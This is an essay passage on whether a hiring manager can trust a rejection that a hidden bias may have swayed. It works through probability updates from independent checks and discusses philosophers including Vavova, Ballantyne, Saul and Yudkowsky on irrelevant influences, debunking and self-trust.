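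Next she searches inward again. She goes through the interview in order while a friend asks what happened next, then imagines other men in the chair. She finds nothing. Using the rates from the paintings, a miss rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, she lowers the probability to 0.15. She doesn't count her first evening's search separately, because she may have failed to remember the same things both times. If she thinks shame would raise her miss rate to 0.7, she lowers the probability only to 0.20. If she had missed nine of the ten famous names, finding nothing should not have reassured her at all.

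Then she asks the colleague who sat in whether she treated anyone differently that week. He says he noticed nothing. She guesses that he would say this nine times in ten if the likeness hadn't swayed her and seven times in ten if it had. The second figure is high because he might miss the difference or be too polite to mention it. The probability that the likeness swayed her falls to 0.12.

Finally, she gives transcripts of this interview and four other applicants' interviews to someone who has never met any of them. Without knowing whom she rejected, he ranks the answers from clear to vague and counts her interruptions. He ranks this applicant's answers last and finds that she interrupted this applicant no more than the others. She estimates that this result would occur eight times in ten if the likeness had played no part and three times in ten if it had, so the probability that it played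 a part falls to 0.05.

| Check | Result | Probability of an influence afterwards | If the check had gone badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier look-alikes | Wider gap for three of six | 0.22 | 0.39 (five of six) |
| Guided inward search | Found nothing | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Colleague who sat in | Noticed nothing | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Reader who never saw him | Answers vague, no extra interruptions | 0.05 | 0.33 |

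For each check, the last column gives the probability she would have reached if it had gone badly after the earlier ones had gone well. The reader's verdict changed her probability more than the inward search did, because he was much more likely to reach that verdict if the likeness had played no part than if it had. He also couldn't have been reacting to the applicant's face. He counted the interruptions because she may have made the answers vague herself by cutting them short.

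Her calculation assumes that the last three checks fail independently. On her figures, only about one in ten managers swayed by the likeness would pass all three. But an influence too slight for her to remember may also be too slight for her colleague to notice or to show in a transcript, so a swayed manager who passes one check is more likely to pass the others. If one in four would pass all three, the final probability should be 0.11 instead of 0.05.

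## If a hidden influence cannot be ruled out, should the judgement be given up?

After four checks, the manager still can't rule out that the likeness swayed her. She puts the probability that it did at 0.05, or at 0.11 if the checks tend to fail together, and searching again would barely lower it. She has to decide whether she can stand by the rejection anyway.

Whether the manager should give up her judgement depends partly on whether the applicant was in fact unsuitable. The likeness could have swayed her against a man who really was wrong for the job, and she could have misjudged him for reasons unrelated to his face. Suppose, with invented figures, that four in ten rejections are mistaken when a likeness swayed the manager, and one in ten when it did not. When she began, the probability of an influence was 0.3, so the probability that she had rejected a suitable man was 0.19. If the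 probability of an influence falls to 0.05, the probability of a mistake is still 0.115, and more than four fifths of that comes from errors unrelated to the likeness.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief as false merely because of how someone came to hold it. For example, a man who believes a horse will win because he likes its name may still be right.

But a bad origin can remove a person's reason for trusting a belief. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives the example of learning that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnotist could as easily have chosen Augusta, which is the capital, but she would have had no more reason to trust that belief and would still have needed to look it up.

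Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because* (White, 2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports his belief.

If the likeness swayed the manager, she can't put much trust in her own impression that the answers were vague. But the reader who ranked this applicant's answers last had only a transcript, so his ranking is also direct evidence that the applicant was unsuitable. She could therefore stand by the rejection even if she came to think she had reached it unfairly.

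### Is it enough to have been lucky?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

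According to Vavova, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such discoveries need not trouble anyone who has good reasons. Cohen still had his arguments, so he could "count it as a piece of luck" that his education had led him to the right view. The manager could similarly say that the answers were vague and that she was lucky to notice.

Vavova objects with a thought experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy, even though her grandmother hates animals. The researchers then write to tell her that they put subliminal cues in the video for half of the participants. Everyone in that half found the data compelling, and the researchers can't tell her whether she was one of them.

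Vavova says the woman has evidence of a 50 per cent chance that she saw the cues. The probability should be higher, because she knows that she was convinced. If each half had 100 people, the video with the cues might convince all 100 who saw it, and the data alone might convince 20 of the others. Then 100 of the 120 convinced people would have seen the cues, a probability of 0.83. She can't dismiss this by saying that pets do help and that she was lucky to see the plain video, because she now has reason to doubt that pets help.

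The experimenter could say the same about herself and be right. She knows that somebody might have shown her subliminal cues at some time, but she has no particular reason to think anyone did. Vavova makes the same point with an example of two friends. One remarks that we might all be brains in vats, which gives nobody a new reason to worry. The other confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put her friend's brain in a vat, which does give the friend a new reason to worry.

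Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they can't use the belief itself, or their arguments for it, to assess their reliability. On this view, people are entitled to trust themselves by default, since the bare possibility of a hidden influence is no reason for doubt. But Dworkin's view allows much more, because it would let the woman keep her opinion after reading the letter.

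Someone might defend Cohen by arguing that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable opinion. If the applicant was a borderline case, a fair manager could have hired or rejected him, so perhaps she made no error even if a likeness decided the matter. Vavova answers that a person can still violate her own standards. If the manager hired somebody last month whose answers were just as vague, she treated the two men inconsistently, even if either decision would have been reasonable by itself.

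White doubts that irrelevant causes are a separate problem. Vavova reports that he thinks they unsettle a belief only through something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong. White considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would have produced opponents of the distinction if it had. He agrees that Cohen should worry here too, but argues that the worry is still about disagreement.

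Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes, for example if a dictator has brainwashed everyone. This seems right, and it applies to hiring too. If the applicant's drawl put off everyone who interviewed him, they would all agree that he was unsuitable, so the manager would have no disagreement to make her suspect its influence.

### The pilot who feels fine

The manager knows only that a likeness sometimes sways people and that they often fail to notice. Nobody has told her that researchers tampered with her judgement. Ballantyne (2015) argues in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that such general findings are evidence about each of us.

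Ballantyne starts from the way people use bias to dismiss opponents, which he calls debunking. At a school music contest, a man says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. A listener who thought Kirsten played better learns that the man is Aksel's father, and reasonably gives his opinion less weight. But people often debunk others on much weaker grounds. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he could sometimes discount the disagreement of respected colleagues because he had more self-knowledge than many of them. Ballantyne replies that most people think themselves less biased than others, so a person needs some reason to think she is an exception before relying on that belief.

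His analogy is a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen at that height makes people reason badly, though their reasoning typically still seems good to them. If the pilot knows this, she should lose confidence in her calculation of how much fuel is left, however sound it seems, until she confirms with an oxygen detector or some other independent method that she is all right.

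The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators tested the effect of thin air on themselves in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Haldane wrote that he had always been confident of his sanity in the chamber, and realised only afterwards that he could not have been sane. In one test, onlookers let air back in because the two men inside were blue and shaking. One of the two men wrote an indignant note about whoever had let it in.

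Ballantyne's main point is sound. If finding no hidden influence is only weak evidence that there is none, the chance that the manager was swayed stays close to the base rate, however fair she feels. But she has less reason to distrust herself than the pilot does, because a likeness may sway only three managers in ten, while the pilot knows that nearly everybody reasons badly without enough oxygen.

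Part of Ballantyne's evidence also looks weaker than it did in 2015. He relied heavily on the bias blind spot, which Mandel and colleagues have since argued may largely reflect how researchers word the question. His argument still holds, because it depends only on the finding that introspection often misses bias. He also warns that people's theories about bias can be wrong, and that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are. The manager should therefore look for evidence that likenesses sway interviewers before she bases a suspicion on that idea.

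The philosopher Jennifer Saul drew a broader conclusion in *Scepticism and Implicit Bias* (2013). As *The Critical Investigation of the Relationship between Implicit Bias and Skepticism* summarises her argument, we have compelling reasons to believe that people's social groups influence our judgements, including how we evaluate claims and arguments. This casts doubt on much more than hiring decisions, because much of what we believe depends on whose word and arguments we have accepted.

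How far this should worry people depends on how often such influences occur and how strong they are. Forscher and colleagues found that changing people's implicit associations had trivial effects on their behaviour, which weakens the case that those associations have a large effect. But employers replied more often to otherwise identical applications when the names sounded white, which is evidence of group bias whatever the mechanism. *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Bias* adds that broad definitions of implicit bias, including one it quotes from Saul, have led to misleading generalisations. A rate measured with résumés may not apply to someone judging a philosophical argument or interviewing a man who looks like an old enemy.

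### Why her own view looks fair to her

Even a manager who accepts these base rates will probably still feel that her own judgement was fair. As Ballantyne says, biased attitudes seem just like unbiased ones to the person who holds them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias* (2022) that whether somebody looks biased to us depends partly on our own opinions. If the manager is convinced that the answers were vague, a colleague who thought them clear will seem too lenient to her, and she will seem too harsh to him.

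The manager also usually drops or softens an opinion when she decides it is biased, so nearly all the opinions she still holds will look unbiased to her. This would be true whether two in a hundred of them were biased or fifty, so it can't reassure her.

Ballantyne mentions an argument that people cannot regard any belief they currently hold as biased. This conclusion seems too strong, because parents admit they are biased about their children, and presumably many still think their children are gifted. Ballantyne hopes that other motives could make it easier to admit bias, as a parent's affection does.

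### Does the doubt undermine itself?

If people shouldn't trust their judgement, perhaps they shouldn't trust their judgement that they are biased. In *The bias paradox*, Mugg and Khalidi point out that we would have to use our own reasoning to discover that we were irrational, and ask whether we might be biased about bias. Similarly, Director argues in *A Dilemma for Saulish Skepticism* that Saul's argument either defeats itself or doesn't lead to scepticism.

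If bias makes all our evaluations of evidence untrustworthy, we can't trust our evaluation of the experiments on bias either. Anyone who does trust that evaluation has to accept that bias has left at least some of our reasoning intact.

The first possibility should comfort the manager less than it might seem to, because an argument that casts doubt on itself can still leave a person with no good reason for confidence. Suppose the pilot reasons that she is probably short of oxygen, then realises that, if so, this reasoning is also suspect. She would be foolish to conclude that her fuel calculation is fine.

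The second possibility describes the manager's position better. Researchers who sent out identical résumés counted the replies, which is much less open to bias than forming an impression of a stranger. She can therefore trust their count while distrusting her own impression. This gives her a reason to check her work without committing her to general scepticism.

Her suspicion may have hidden causes too, such as a low mood or a friend's accusation that she bears grudges. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident in her estimate of 0.3, and would have said 0.1 if she weren't so scrupulous. Averaging the two, weighted by her confidence, gives 0.26. Then she wonders whether this second thought was just an excuse. She gives that a 20 per cent chance, and would go back to 0.3 if it were true, so her estimate becomes 0.27. Each further doubt moves the figure less, so the regress neither removes her suspicion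 nor makes it overwhelming. She can stop when another round would make no difference to what she does.

### General doubt and specific evidence

Another objection is that this kind of doubt would undermine every judgement anyone makes. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued against people who recommend general self-distrust. As he reconstructs their rule, someone who thinks she reasons well should assume she is as fallible as the average person who thinks the same of themselves, and ignore anything that might set her apart.

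Yudkowsky argues that the rule has absurd consequences. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers often believe they are awake. If a person may consider only that she seems to be awake, she should think there is about a one in three chance that she is dreaming. He also asks why people who defer to the majority don't defer to it about the existence of God. He thinks a person should estimate her own reliability using everything she knows, including what she has learned about reasoning and how much she has practised it.

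He is right that ignoring relevant evidence is a mistake. But the evidence has to distinguish people who are reliable from people who aren't. Waking life usually differs from dreams in ways that a person who is awake can notice, but the manager might feel that she had been fair whether or not she had.

Having studied bias may not help her much either. Ballantyne reports that Wilson and Brekke are pessimistic about whether even trained psychologists who know the research can correct for bias. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warns that such knowledge can give people more ways to argue against anything they don't like. If her colleague had admired the applicant, the manager could have attributed his opinion to a halo effect and never asked whether the same effect explained hers.

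Yudkowsky does defer to others when he has specific evidence that he should. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. She wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. He spent about two months helping to write a careful script, which failed. She had understood his reasons and still disagreed, and he had wrongly trusted his own judgement about which of them was more likely to be right. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons.

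The manager's evidence lies somewhere between a general worry about human nature and the letter from the researchers. She knows that the applicant resembles a particular man she disliked, and she could estimate how often such resemblances matter. That justifies checking this rejection, but not distrusting her belief that the applicant arrived at two o'clock.

A small general probability of bias can also justify changing a procedure, even if it doesn't justify abandoning any one judgement. If each of the manager's next twenty decisions has an independent 5 per cent chance of being swayed by an irrelevant likeness, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be. She would be wrong to discard all twenty, but she has good reason to start marking written answers before she meets the applicants.

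### A restaurant and a job

How sure the manager needs to be depends on what happens if she is wrong. Before she sent the transcripts to the reader, the probability that the likeness had swayed her was 0.12. Suppose the reader needs an hour, and she thinks wrongly rejecting a suitable man is as bad as wasting 200 hours. With the earlier figure of four mistakes in ten, the probability that the likeness swayed her and she made a mistake is 0.048. If the reader would catch half of such mistakes, asking him takes one hour and saves the equivalent of 4.8 hours on average. Asking him would be worthwhile if the probability of an influence was above 0.025.

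Suppose that, as before, there is a 0.12 probability that she avoided a restaurant because its owner looked like her former colleague, and the same chance as in the first case that this led her to a worse dinner. If a worse dinner is as bad to her as losing an hour, asking a friend who would catch half of such mistakes saves her about a minute and a half on average, so she may as well go where she likes. She should be equally confident in both cases that she was fair, because the probability of a hidden influence is the same.

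These calculations count only mistakes caused by the likeness. The reader would also catch some ordinary mistakes, which are more common on these figures. A second opinion on a job application could therefore be worth having even if the manager did not suspect herself. A third reader would probably add less, since he would tend to miss what the others missed in the same transcript.

If the manager chooses a bad dinner, she is the one who suffers for it, but a bad rejection mostly harms the applicant, who never agreed to the risk. He may have a complaint even if he was unsuitable, because he could reasonably expect her to judge him on his merits. If the influence had been his race rather than his face, the employer could be legally liable even if no one showed that the applicant deserved the job.

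She can't avoid the problem by suspending judgement either. If she makes no decision about the applicant, he doesn't get the job, which for him is the same as a rejection. She could lower her confidence in her verdict and let someone who has never met her former colleague decide. Ballantyne points out that deans and journal editors withdraw from decisions in which they might be biased. They don't have to find any bias in themselves first, so the manager could also withdraw even if she had looked for bias and found none.
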